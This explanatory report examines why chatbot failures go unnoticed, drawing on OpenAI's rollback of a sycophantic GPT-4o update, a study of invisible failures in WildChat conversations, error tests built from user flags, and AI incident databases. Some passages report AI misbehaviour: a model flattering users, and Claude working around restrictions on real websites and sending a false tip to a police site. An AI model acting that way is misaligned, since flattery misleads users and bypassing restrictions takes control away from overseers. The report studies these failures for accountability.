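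The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It called this an early assessment and reported no test of the thumbs signal alone, so it is uncertain how much that signal contributed.

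User approval also influenced the decision to launch. The update generally did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small number of users and compare their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. None of the checks required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than a few testers' unease and launched the update.

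By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The episode is also evidence that people can notice a failure quickly even when they tend to reward it. The update drew a public backlash, and OpenAI reversed it within days of release, partly because of user feedback.

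The launch revealed what the A/B tests had missed partly because it reached far more people. Suppose one user in 10,000 found the flattery bad enough to post examples in public. A test with 20,000 users would include two such people, and their thumbs-down ratings would barely change the average. Among 500 million users, there would be 50,000, and they could compare examples with one another. A small minority can reveal a problem even while most users give the model good ratings. The sudden change probably also made the flattery easier to notice, because people remembered how ChatGPT had answered them a week earlier.

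A subtler version of the April 2025 GPT-4o update that caused the backlash would probably have gone unnoticed. Cheng's study asked people to imagine themselves in disputes where the Reddit community had judged their side wrong. Flattering replies made them about two points more confident, on a seven-point scale, that they were right, and they rated those replies above critical ones. The flattering replies were ordinary output from GPT-4o as it stood in November 2024, five months before the update. The April version passed its A/B tests, so a milder one would have passed more easily and given the expert testers less to feel uneasy about. OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. If it had spread the same shift over several of them, users might never have seen a change large enough to object to.

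OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and promising to block a launch over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good. Neither measure depends on users recognising flattery. The company also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice people come to regret, such as the messages Claude's users wished they had not sent, but it will not help much with users who still believe what a chatbot told them, because their long-term satisfaction may also be high.

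## What user reactions reveal about chatbot failures

Ratings are a form of explicit feedback, which is anything a user does to judge a reply, such as clicking a button, reporting a factual error or typing "that's wrong." Companies also study implicit feedback, which is behaviour that may reveal a judgment the user never states. For example, a user who repeats or rewords a question, or leaves halfway through a task, may have been unhappy with the reply.

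Implicit feedback can reveal unreported failures, because people who would never file a complaint will still reword a question. It helps much less with failures that users don't notice, because users have to see that a reply fell short before they try again. The tenant who believed the thirty-day deadline only thanked the chatbot, and software would probably count that as praise. Implicit feedback is also ambiguous, since a user who leaves halfway through a task may already have what they needed.

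### Failures in 100,000 conversations

Potts and Sudhof tried to measure how many failures such signals miss, and found that users showed no overt reaction to 79% of the failures. Their data came from WildChat, a collection of just over a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. People let researchers publish their conversations, with identifying details removed, in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. Potts and Sudhof randomly sampled 100,000 of the English-language conversations after excluding immediate refusals, explicit content and attempts to defeat the chatbot's safeguards.

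Language models did the labelling, because a thorough check of a single conversation can require extensive research. It had two stages:

1. Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4) went through each conversation turn by turn, looking for 63 signals. Fifty described the chatbot's behaviour, such as contradicting itself, and 13 described the user's, such as expressing frustration or repeating a request.
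2. Opus read a short report of those signals, which showed where the three models had agreed, and decided whether the conversation contained a failure and whether the user had reacted. It did not see the conversation itself at this stage.

Opus found a failure in 62,557 conversations. It labelled 49,368 of these (79%) invisible, 7,632 (12%) visible and 5,557 (9%) mixed, meaning the user reacted to some problems but not others.

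Potts and Sudhof sorted the invisible failures into eight types, and a conversation could belong to several. The next table lists seven of them and, judging by their definitions, whether the user would have known that something was wrong. The eighth, for failures that fit no other type, applied to only ten conversations.

| Type | What happens | Would the user know? |
|---|---|---|
| Walkaway | The user leaves with the goal unmet and raises no objection | Possibly |
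| Silent mismatch | The chatbot gives a plausible answer to a different question | Possibly |
| Confidence trap | The chatbot states something false with certainty and the user accepts it | No |
| Drift | The conversation moves away from the user's goal | Possibly |
| Contradiction unravel | The chatbot reverses an earlier statement without admitting it | Possibly |
| Death spiral | The user keeps asking or correcting and gets much the same reply | Usually |
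| Partial recovery | The chatbot or user corrects a failure, but the goal is not fully met | Usually, at least in part |

The most common failures were the walkaway, the silent mismatch and the confidence trap, each of which occurred more often than all visible failures combined. Only the confidence trap requires, by definition, that the user believed the error.

### Why programmers' complaints stand out

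Among the ten most common subjects, software development had the strongest association with visible failures. Potts and Sudhof suggest that this is because code is easy to verify and many of the people who ask for it are experts who can spot a mistake and will tell the chatbot about it. An error message also gives a programmer something definite to paste into the next turn, which the tenant did not have. But a program can run without errors and still contain a security hole, so the visible failures in software probably come from those that stop the program or change what it displays.

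Silent mismatches were associated with creative writing, where a competent story can still miss what the user had in mind, and confidence traps with subjects that depend on factual knowledge. Potts and Sudhof measured association by comparing how often two labels occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. This method can exaggerate rare combinations, and the same contrasts were weaker in plain percentages.

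Potts and Sudhof argue that subjects with few visible failures may deserve more concern, because users there are not identifying the errors. A company that assigned engineers according to complaints would instead put most of them to work on code.

### How much of the 79% went unnoticed

The 79% is the share of failed conversations in which the user didn't mention a problem, so it includes users who noticed one and said nothing. If half of the silent users had noticed a problem, the share in which the user noticed nothing would be about 40%, and the transcripts would be the same.

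Most of the silent users also had little opportunity to react. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and received one reply. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at conversations with more than one turn, the share of failures that were invisible fell from 79% to 50%.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many invisible failures came from single-turn conversations, which ended after the chatbot's first reply. If users couldn't react visibly in those, all 13,189 visible and mixed failures came from longer conversations, where they made up half of the failures. That implies about 26,400 failed conversations with several turns and about 36,200 with one. Nearly three quarters of the invisible failures would then come from single-turn conversations.

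Some of those users were surely misled, since a convincing wrong answer gives no reason to write again. Others may have recognised a useless reply and turned to a search engine, or asked again in a new conversation, where their reaction would be in a different transcript. The 50% is a fairer figure for people who continued the conversation, but it is also biased, because a visibly wrong first reply is one reason to continue. If the labels are right, users noticed something in at least 21% of all failed conversations and at least half of the longer ones, but neither percentage measures the share of failures they missed.

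Potts and Sudhof conclude that a monitoring system that looks for complaints, corrections and negative sentiment would catch just 12% of failures. This is slightly too pessimistic, because such signs also appear in mixed conversations, where the user notices one problem but misses another. With those included, the system could find 21% of the failed conversations, although in about two fifths of them it would also miss the problem that the user missed.

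### What agreement between models shows

All of these figures depend on the models' judgment of what counts as a failure. To test the labelling, Potts and Sudhof had Opus and GPT-5.4 label the same 10,000 conversations and calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agreed and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

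When the two models read the conversations directly, they agreed 78% of the time on whether there had been any failure, with a kappa of 0.42. When they worked from the reports of signals instead, agreement rose to 93% and kappa to 0.85. Potts and Sudhof chose the second method for this reason. But both models were then reading the same summary, which had already settled most of the points they might have disagreed about, so they could agree more often even if the summary was wrong.

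The headline agreement of 94% also makes the method look more reliable than it is. It is the average agreement on four yes-or-no questions, one for each possible label (no failure, visible, invisible and mixed). If one model chooses "visible" and the other "mixed", they still count as agreeing on the two labels that neither chose. The published figures imply that the models gave the same label to about 88% of conversations when they worked from reports, and to a little over 70% when they read the conversations.

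In the first stage, the models agreed more on what users did than on whether the chatbot was right. Kappa was 0.70 for whether the user had corrected the chatbot and 0.49 for whether the chatbot had made a factual error. The walkaway was the hardest type to identify, with a kappa of only 0.16 when the models read the transcripts. This is not surprising, because Potts and Sudhof define a walkaway by the absence of any signal from the user.

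Two models can share a false belief, so agreement between them does not establish accuracy. Potts and Sudhof argue that their graders could detect failures reliably because the graders were far more capable than the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models that wrote the replies. This argument is reasonable for factual errors but weaker for silent mismatches, where the grader has to guess what the user wanted and overrule someone who seemed content.

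False alarms would mostly inflate the count of invisible failures, because a visible failure is supported by the user's objection and an invisible one only by the grader's judgment. They would affect the main result, the invisible share of failures, less than the overall failure rate. If a fifth of the invisible failures were false alarms, the invisible share would fall from 79% to 75%. If half were, it would fall to 65%, and the share of conversations with any failure would fall from 63% to 38%. Counting errors that the graders missed would raise the invisible share, because most users probably missed them too.

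### The same prompts on newer models

Because the chatbots in WildChat are now several generations old, Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 single-turn prompts from the collection. These were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 and the Claude models that had helped with the labelling, Opus and Sonnet. The graders judged 41.7% of the original models' replies to be failures, compared with under 10% for the newer models.

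The improvement was uneven. Among 2,000 replies, the graders found that the original models drifted off topic 74 times and Sonnet never did. Sonnet also less often failed to ask for needed clarification (434 times, compared with 790). But it more often gave users more than they had asked for (558 times, compared with 344).

Newer models surely fail less on these prompts, but how much less is uncertain. The starting figure of 41.7% is well below the failure rate of about 57% that the main study's totals imply for single-turn conversations, by the estimate above. The graders also no longer had an advantage over the models being graded, because they were among those models. Opus decided the labels for its own replies, and the other two models that marked signals, Sonnet and GPT-5.4, had also written some of the answers. A model that gives a wrong answer because it has learned something false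 is likely to approve that answer when grading it.

Potts and Sudhof also report that the vast majority of the newer models' failures remained invisible. But the rerun cannot show whether users would have noticed these failures, because no user read the new replies. With nobody to object, a failure had almost no way of being visible. The walkaway was still among the most common failure types even though there was no user to walk away, so Opus must have inferred it from replies that left the request unresolved.

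It therefore remains unknown whether people now notice a larger or smaller share of chatbot failures than they did in 2023. The remaining errors could be subtler, or users could have become better at finding them. To find out, researchers would need real people to read the new replies, and some way to distinguish those who believed an error from those who noticed it but said nothing.

### Tests built from errors that users flagged

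OpenAI also uses explicit feedback to test for factual errors, taking the questions from conversations that users flagged for such errors. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), a language model with web access checks the new model's replies for factual errors. OpenAI then calculates the share of claims that are wrong and the share of replies with at least one wrong claim.

OpenAI cited such a test when it announced GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and again for GPT-5.5 Instant in May. Later results appear in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety document for two models released to ChatGPT users in August, and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The table also includes the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

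| New model (2026) | Compared with | Result on flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March) | GPT-5.2 | Claims 33% less likely to be false; replies 18% less likely to contain an error |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | GPT-5.5 | Slightly fewer errors; flagged error repeated significantly less often |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rates roughly 60% lower |
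| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rates roughly 30% lower |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Substantially fewer errors; flagged error repeated significantly less often |

These reductions cannot be multiplied into a single long-run trend because the comparison model changes from row to row, and the set of flagged conversations may also change as users flag errors in newer models.

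The two figures for GPT-5.4 differ because a reply contains many claims. Suppose each reply makes ten claims, and each claim has a 15% chance of being false, independently of the others. About 80% of replies would contain an error. If the chance fell by a third, to 10%, the share of replies with an error would fall by only 19%, to about 65%. This smaller fall is usually more informative for a reader who will act on the whole reply. The share of false claims can also fall just because a model adds more true statements around the same mistake.

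Some of OpenAI's other figures are easy to mistake for results on flagged conversations. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that replies with at least one factual error fell by 62% for Luna and 68% for Sol, but these figures come from financial, medical and legal prompts. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a hallucination rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears to concern false statements about the model's own abilities. Forlini's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that OpenAI briefly changed the 4.2% to 2% before restoring it. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card did not give the number of test items in OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark.

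### What flagged conversations can show

A collection of flagged conversations is useful for checking whether a known mistake has disappeared or returned. It cannot be used to estimate the overall error rate, as OpenAI warns, because every conversation in it was selected for containing an error.

The collection includes only conversations in which users flagged something, so it will omit a question about rent deadlines if every tenant who received the wrong answer believed it. OpenAI says the collection covers cases where factual problems "have harmed the user experience", but an error may not harm the experience of a user who believes it.

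Another of OpenAI's tests can partly show how much this matters. Its main set of factual prompts is representative of ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts, and OpenAI does not describe the prompts as chosen because of user complaints. In August, OpenAI reported that error rates on both this set and the flagged conversations fell by roughly 60% for Sol and 30% for Luna. For those two models, the flagged conversations therefore gave about the same estimate of relative progress as the broader set. However, the same type of grader judged both sets, so both results would leave out errors that it tends to miss.

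Users also sometimes object to correct answers. In the experiment by Friedman and colleagues, professionals judged between 19% and 29% of correct answers to be wrong, depending on length. OpenAI does not say in its descriptions of the test whether anyone confirmed the flagged errors before using them. If some flags were wrong, a new model that repeated the correct answer could appear to have reproduced an error, and one that agreed with the mistaken user could appear to have improved. The grader can check claims independently on the web, which should limit this problem in the count of all errors.

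### Regression to the mean

Choosing prompts because a model once answered them badly can also make the model appear to improve when it hasn't changed. Language models usually generate replies with some randomness, so a model may answer a question wrongly one day and correctly the next. A collection of wrong answers will therefore include some prompts that the model usually gets right, and its results on those will improve when it is tested again. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, the tendency of cases selected for an extreme result to be closer to average the next time.

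Suppose an old model answers 1,000 prompts. It gets 40 of the 800 easy ones wrong (5%) and 100 of the 200 hard ones wrong (50%), for a total of 140 errors. Users flag every error, and the company puts those 140 prompts into a test. If the old model answers them again, it should get about 2 of the 40 easy ones and 50 of the 100 hard ones wrong. Its error rate on these prompts would fall from 100% to about 37%, even though the model hasn't changed.

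Now suppose a new model halves the error rate on hard prompts to 25% but doubles the rate on easy ones to 10%.

| Expected errors | All 1,000 prompts | 140 flagged prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, original answers | 140 | 140 |
| Old model, fresh answers | 140 | 52 |
| New model, fresh answers | 130 | 29 |

A company that compared the new model's 29 errors with the 140 original ones would report a 79% improvement. If it had both models answer the prompts again, it would compare 29 errors with 52 and report a 44% improvement. The second comparison removes regression to the mean because both models get a new attempt. But it still exaggerates the real improvement across all prompts, which is only 7%, because the new model improved only on hard prompts, and these make up 71% of the flagged collection but 20% of the original set.

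OpenAI's descriptions of this test do not explicitly say that the older models answered the flagged prompts again, but they probably did. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) states that comparison values come from the latest versions of earlier models and so may differ slightly from the values published at launch. Later cards contain similar notes. Those values would not change unless OpenAI reran the tests. If it also reran this one, simple regression to the mean does not explain the 33% or the 37.3%.

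A test built from one model's errors is biased against that model, even if it answers the prompts again. Suppose an old and a new model each make 105 errors on 1,000 prompts. The old model gets 60 of 100 tax questions wrong, the new one gets 60 of 100 questions about drug doses wrong, and each gets 5% of everything else wrong. If both then answer the 105 prompts that the old model got wrong, the old model should make about 38 errors and the new one about 8. The old model appears to make almost five times as many errors, although the two are equally accurate on the full set. A test built from the new model's errors would favour the old one by the same margin.

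OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in another test on the Astra card. That test uses prompts that attacker models wrote to get past the safeguards of GPT models, and OpenAI says that lower scores for two earlier models are expected because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. For the flagged conversations, it cautions only about the absolute error rates, not the comparison between models. The size of any advantage to the newer model depends on which models the flagged conversations came from. The advantage could be small if most came from models older than both of those being compared, but it could account for much of the reported gain if they came mainly from the immediate predecessor. OpenAI says only that they came from users of its "prior models".

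## What AI incident databases record and miss

Flagged conversations stay inside the company that collects them, so regulators, journalists and researchers who want to know how often AI does harm mostly turn to public incident databases. These databases depend on news coverage. Someone has to notice a failure and tell a journalist about it, and the journalist has to think it worth a story.

### From news story to database entry

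Anyone can submit a news report to the AI Incident Database through a web form. Editors review it and combine reports about the same event into one numbered incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the 962 incidents in the database in March 2025, each based on one to 58 reports. Most contributors had submitted a single report, while a handful had submitted hundreds, and the most prolific were current or former editors. The database's contents therefore depend heavily on what a few people look for.

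*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incidents that the database added between May and July 2026, about 15 of which come from Kosovo. Atherton, one of the editors, had seen reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election, so he searched the local press and found earlier cases that had received little or no attention abroad. He warns that such clusters don't measure how often harm occurs in a place. The same applies to countries with few entries, where perhaps nobody has made a similar search yet.

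The OECD's monitor uses software instead of volunteers. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into an "event". Language models label each AI-related event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. They then label the individual articles in the same way, and the majority label determines how the event is classified. The monitor adds articles to an event for four days. The OECD acknowledges that later coverage is likely to be recorded as a separate event, so a story that develops slowly can be counted twice.

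This method covers more than the English-language press. Entries dated 1 December 2026 on the OECD's *AIM* page include cases from Egypt, South Korea and Bangladesh. It also records events in which nobody was hurt, such as a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit. Such entries are hazards, but the headline total combines hazards and incidents.

Both collections favour harm that is sudden, newsworthy and recognisably linked to AI. The AI Incident Database has an entry for a father in Somerset who lost £140,000 after seeing a deepfake of a well-known financial journalist. A tenant who loses the right to contest a rent increase is unlikely to make the news, even after working out that a chatbot caused the loss.

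An incident's connection with AI can be loose. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. People can recognise a deepfake as AI output without knowing which program produced it, but a wrong date on a tenant's calendar doesn't show that AI was involved. The count also doesn't show the size of the harm. Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, which is recorded as one incident.

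### Totals without a denominator

The AI Incident Database's incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026. The *AI Incident Roundup* for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025) shows 101 new incidents. The database added 108 in the next three months (Atherton, 2026), about 109 in the three after that, and 148 in the latest batch. The OECD's total is about twelve times as large. It rose from about 17,600 entries on the OECD's page in mid-September 2026 to about 19,500 at the start of December, or roughly 24 a day.

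The count rose from 109 to 148 in one quarter, but by the dates in Atherton's list, fewer than 60 of the 148 incidents happened in those three months. Nearly all the others were older, some from 2020, and were added when editors worked through earlier coverage. The increase therefore does not mean that harm rose by a third.

Growth over longer periods is harder to dismiss. Booth reports that incidents rose by 50% a year between 2022 and 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had more incidents than all of 2024. Atherton told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny. Reports of malicious use, such as scams, rose eightfold from 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025.

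*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) explains why nobody can say what a rise in reported harms means. A rate is the number of harms divided by the number of opportunities for harm. If reported harms double, AI systems may be failing more often, people may be detecting or reporting more of the failures, or people may be using AI twice as much. Without a count of uses, the data fit all three explanations equally well.

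Santoro treats self-driving cars as the exception. Companies know how many miles their cars have driven, and US rules require them to report crashes, so a regulator can compare crashes per million miles between companies and years. Deepfakes and automated hiring have no agreed unit to count, and no register. Medicine has several possible units. Suppose a hospital records ten harms to patients in a month in which its AI systems produced 200,000 outputs, doctors responded to 5,000 AI recommendations, and 1,000 patients had some contact with AI. The rate is 0.005% if the hospital divides by outputs, 0.2% if it divides by recommendations, and 1% if it divides by patients.

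The OECD uses the amount of AI news as a stand-in for AI use, and notes that incidents have fallen as a share of that news. But the amount of AI news also depends on investment, elections and product launches. Suppose stories about harm double from 1,000 to 2,000 a year, while all AI stories quadruple from 50,000 to 200,000. The share falls from 2% to 1%, but if use grows by only half, stories about harm rise by a third relative to use.

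Even a perfect count of uses would give only the rate of *recorded* harm. Crash rates are informative because the miles driven are known and a crash usually leaves visible damage. A chatbot company knows exactly how many questions its model answered, but it doesn't know how many of the answers were wrong.

### A study of 499 generative-AI incidents

Researchers often use these databases to decide which risks deserve attention. For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues collected every incident in which generative AI was at fault from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar public collection. Two of the researchers labelled all 499 incidents by hand, recording up to two harms and two harmed groups for each, and as many causes as applied.

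How people used the AI was a cause in 301 incidents, or 60%. The most frequent cause was malicious use, such as fraud and sexual deepfakes, with 198 incidents. Undisclosed or unwelcome use, where people had expected human work, accounted for 80, and hallucination for 56. Most incidents harmed people who had not been using the AI. The largest category of harm, mainly impersonation and the loss of rights over one's work or likeness, affected someone other than the user in 177 of 178 cases.

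Li and colleagues conclude that governments and companies should prioritize non-technical measures, such as disclosure rules and public education about AI. They also say that their data are probably unrepresentative, that the press may over-report sensational subjects such as deepfakes, and that people may hide their use of AI at work. These caveats weaken the conclusion considerably. The victim of a sexual deepfake knows about the harm and has every reason to object, but a user who believes a false answer doesn't know there is anything to object to. Harm to users is therefore likely to be rare in the record even if it is common.

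A difference in recording rates could reverse the order. If a case of harm from hallucination was less than 28% as likely to be recorded as a case of harm from malicious use, then harm from hallucination was more common (56 ÷ 198 = 0.28). If it was a tenth as likely, harm from hallucination was nearly three times as common. Nobody has measured either recording rate. The label "over-reliance" appears once among the 499 incidents, although the experiments on automation bias and on persuasive chatbots found that many people accepted wrong answers.

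Harm that builds up over months also rarely qualifies as an incident, because both databases record single events and AIAAIC's definition requires a "sudden" one. Where a report didn't establish whether anyone was hurt, the researchers assumed the worst plausible outcome. For instance, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they coded the case as if the decision had been wrong. The figures therefore include some harm that may not have happened, and they still miss harm that nobody reported.

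### Fabricated court citations

The hallucinations that do appear in the databases often involve a court. In Li and colleagues' data, all but one of the incidents that combined hallucination with harm to human rights or civil liberties involved false AI-generated material submitted to a court. Of the 148 incidents added in the summer of 2026, 11 concern invented or inaccurate legal material in filings or rulings. Those responsible reportedly include large American law firms and Britain's Crown Prosecution Service.

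Courts are unusually good at detecting and recording AI failures. A citation includes the names of the parties and where to find the decision, so anyone can check within minutes whether the case exists. The opposing lawyer is paid to look for weaknesses. A judge who finds an invented case may sanction the lawyer in a public order, which gives journalists a name, a document and often an admission that AI was involved. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a separate database of court decisions about such material, and he adds a case only after a judge has dealt with the problem.

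Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot whether courts have ever excused a tenant's late objection. The chatbot cites a real decision and reports that the judge excused the delay, but the judge only remarked that a delay might be excusable in other circumstances. A search confirms that the case exists, which makes the argument look sounder. An opponent who reads the whole decision will probably treat the misreading as ordinary advocacy. The judge may then accept the argument, or reject it without suspecting AI.

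Invented quotations from real cases fall between the two, because anyone who checks the case will find the words missing. In one entry, Westlaw's CoCounsel, a legal research tool, reportedly produced false quotations for a filing in a federal case. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, cite research in which specialised legal tools hallucinated at high rates although their makers had advertised them as free of hallucinations.

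Opponents can miss even invented cases. India's National Company Law Tribunal reportedly relied on precedents AI had made up, in a matter dated August 2024 that the database added two years later. Still, courts surely catch a much larger share of invented cases than of misread ones. If better tools stop inventing cases but keep misreading real ones, the number of sanctioned lawyers will fall much faster than the number of misleading filings.

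### Correcting the counts for misclassification

One recent project tried to correct incident counts. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, publishes a list of the ten most important risks in applications built on language models, and its 2026 list appeared in August. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compared a survey of about 29 practitioners with 6,639 incident records, which language models had sorted into 20 categories of risk.

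The models made mistakes in sorting, so the researchers adjusted for two quantities. Precision is the share of records in a category that belong there. Recall is the share of records belonging to a category that the models put there. In simplified form,

$$\text{estimated number} = \frac{\text{records in the category} \times \text{precision}}{\text{recall}}.$$

If the models put 100 records in a category, 80% of those records belong there, and they make up half of all the records that belong, the estimate is 100 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 160.

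Most of the records (6,297) are security advisories about software flaws. The other 342 are news summaries of AI harm, taken from AIAAIC. The researchers had no measurement of precision for these summaries, and no measurement of recall in 16 of the 20 categories. They assumed that precision could be anything from 0 to 100%, averaging 50%, and that recall was about 1%. With those averages, each news record counts as 0.5 / 0.01 = 50 incidents.

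The next table shows the effect that assumption can have by comparing two hypothetical categories, one with 20 news records and one with 300 security records. Precision and recall are both 90% for the second category.

| Assumed recall for news records | 20 news records count as | 300 security records count as | Which category ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 300 | News |
| 5% | 200 | 300 | Security |
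| 25% | 40 | 300 | Security |

The order changes at a recall of about 3.3%. Lambros and Wilson's full model is less fragile because it combines the two kinds of record and uses ranges instead of single values. But 90% of the range it allows for recall lies between about 0.05% and 2.9%, so before any adjustment for precision, one record could represent anywhere from 34 to nearly 2,000 incidents. This wide range helps explain why many categories could occupy any of ten or more positions in the incident ranking.

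A recall of 1% is also hard to interpret. If the models had put seven news records in a category, the formula would imply that about 350 belonged there, but only 342 exist. So the assumption can't describe what the models missed in the collection, except in nearly empty categories. It makes more sense as a guess about incidents that never entered the collection, though the collection has no data that could test it.

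The two rankings differed most on misinformation, which came second by incidents and thirteenth by expert vote. Lambros and Wilson note that its incident rank is based on the news records. How much the assumed recall affects that rank depends on whether misinformation is one of the four categories with a measured value. Their robustness tests changed the models that did the sorting but not the assumed recall, so the stable ranking they found doesn't show how much that assumption matters.

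Across all categories, the two rankings agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.20 and a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. The practical effect on the OWASP list is limited, because expert votes carry three quarters of the weight, and misinformation came seventh. That weighting limits the effect of any correction, good or bad, which would be a drawback if experts, like everyone else, tend to overlook failures that nobody complains about.

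### Failures discovered late

Some failures enter the record long after they happen. Anthropic reported on 9 October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

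In July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, which kept it from misleading an investigation but also gave nobody a reason to ask where it came from. The recipient could dismiss it without knowing that an AI had sent it. The company that ran the AI did not find out for weeks, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

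This failure was more likely than most to be discovered because it happened inside a company that studies its model's behaviour. A business that lets an AI agent fill in web forms may never review what the agent sent.

Failures to act can take longer still to reach a database. In 2023, Google's earthquake alert system reportedly underestimated a major earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. The AI Incident Database added this case in summer 2026. Its editors may be responsible for much of that delay, but people who receive no warning also have no message to complain about.

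### Mandatory, voluntary and public reporting

Reporting rules could reduce the dependence on journalists. Gailmard and colleagues compared 11 systems, most of them American, for reporting harm from drugs, vehicles, cyberattacks and other sources. The systems differ mainly in who reports and why.

| Kind of reporting | Example | Why people report | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | Makers of self-driving systems report crashes to the US road safety agency | The law requires it | Events below the threshold |
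| Voluntary | Pilots report near misses to a system that NASA runs | They want to prevent a repeat, and the system protects them from penalties | Events that people find embarrassing or not worth the time |
| Public | Patients report side effects to the US drug regulator | They were harmed or worried | Harm that they don't connect with the product |

Gailmard and colleagues recommend mandatory reports for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports for the rest. They warn that broad or vague reporting duties can swamp an agency with poor reports, and that people under-report in voluntary systems even when those systems protect them. Hospitals have found the same under-reporting when they compared staff reports with patients' charts.

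McGregor (2026) points out in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that AI companies have a particular reason to keep quiet about harm, since people suing them can demand to see any written record of it as evidence. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, had expected companies and governments to share incidents widely, but writes that after eight years this has not happened as hoped. Many companies do collect complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". The database's editors have also begun recording companies' official responses to incidents, but Richards and colleagues found a response in only 5.8% of the incidents added since then.

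The European Union and California have both passed laws requiring some AI incidents to be reported. In April 2026, Santoro expected the incident-reporting provisions of the EU's AI Act to take effect that August. At that time, the Act defined a "serious incident" by four kinds of harm, including serious harm to a person's health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. California's SB 53, which covers developers of the most advanced models, sets some thresholds very high, such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. The harm from a chatbot that gives thousands of tenants the wrong deadline could fall far below those thresholds.

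### A stress test of escalation rules

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) asked whether such rules would pick out the right incidents. They designed eight criteria based on the AI laws and on practice in fields such as public health and finance. They applied these criteria to ten cases and judged that five called for international action, two for a lower-level alert and three for neither.

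The criteria worked well for sudden and severe events, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack that used Claude, but were harder to apply to gradual harm. At the peak, people used the chatbot Grok to make about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent. Each image scored only two or three on a five-point severity scale, and the case qualified only because one criterion allowed related events to count as a group. EU rules already require banks to group computer failures that share a cause. SB 53 has no such provision, and the AI Act mentions harm spreading at scale but doesn't specify how to detect it.

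Gomez and colleagues identify three other weaknesses in current rules:

- Most duties begin only after confirmed harm. A developer may see its model help someone towards a weapon but never learn what that person did next.
- Some legal terms have no practical test. A developer can't easily tell from its data whether harm to someone's health was "serious".
- The rules assume separate events, although some harm is continuous. The paper's example is the roughly 500,000 people a week, or 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, who show possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations.

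Ten cases are too few to estimate how often the criteria fail, and the people who wrote the criteria also chose the cases. All ten cases had already come to public attention, so the exercise cannot show how the criteria would treat a failure that nobody had reported.

One of its findings does bear on unnoticed failures. Developers can see what their models do but seldom what happens to the user afterwards, while doctors, courts and families see the harm but not the conversation. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry" and use it to argue for mandatory reporting. But a duty to report what one knows will not connect the conversation to the harm. In the tenant's case, neither the developer, whose transcript ends with a thank-you, nor the housing office, which has a late form, has anything to report.

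Requiring developers to look for harm could reveal such cases even if no user objected, provided that developers checked conversations whether or not anyone had complained. Gomez and colleagues propose that developers continuously measure agreed kinds of harm and report when the rate rises unusually or crosses a set limit, much as banks track losses from fraud. This would require shared definitions, which do not yet exist. OpenAI counts signs of mental illness and Anthropic counts "disempowerment potential", which overlap only partly. A rule that required reports only when the rate rose would miss a chatbot that had given tenants wrong deadlines at the same rate since its launch.

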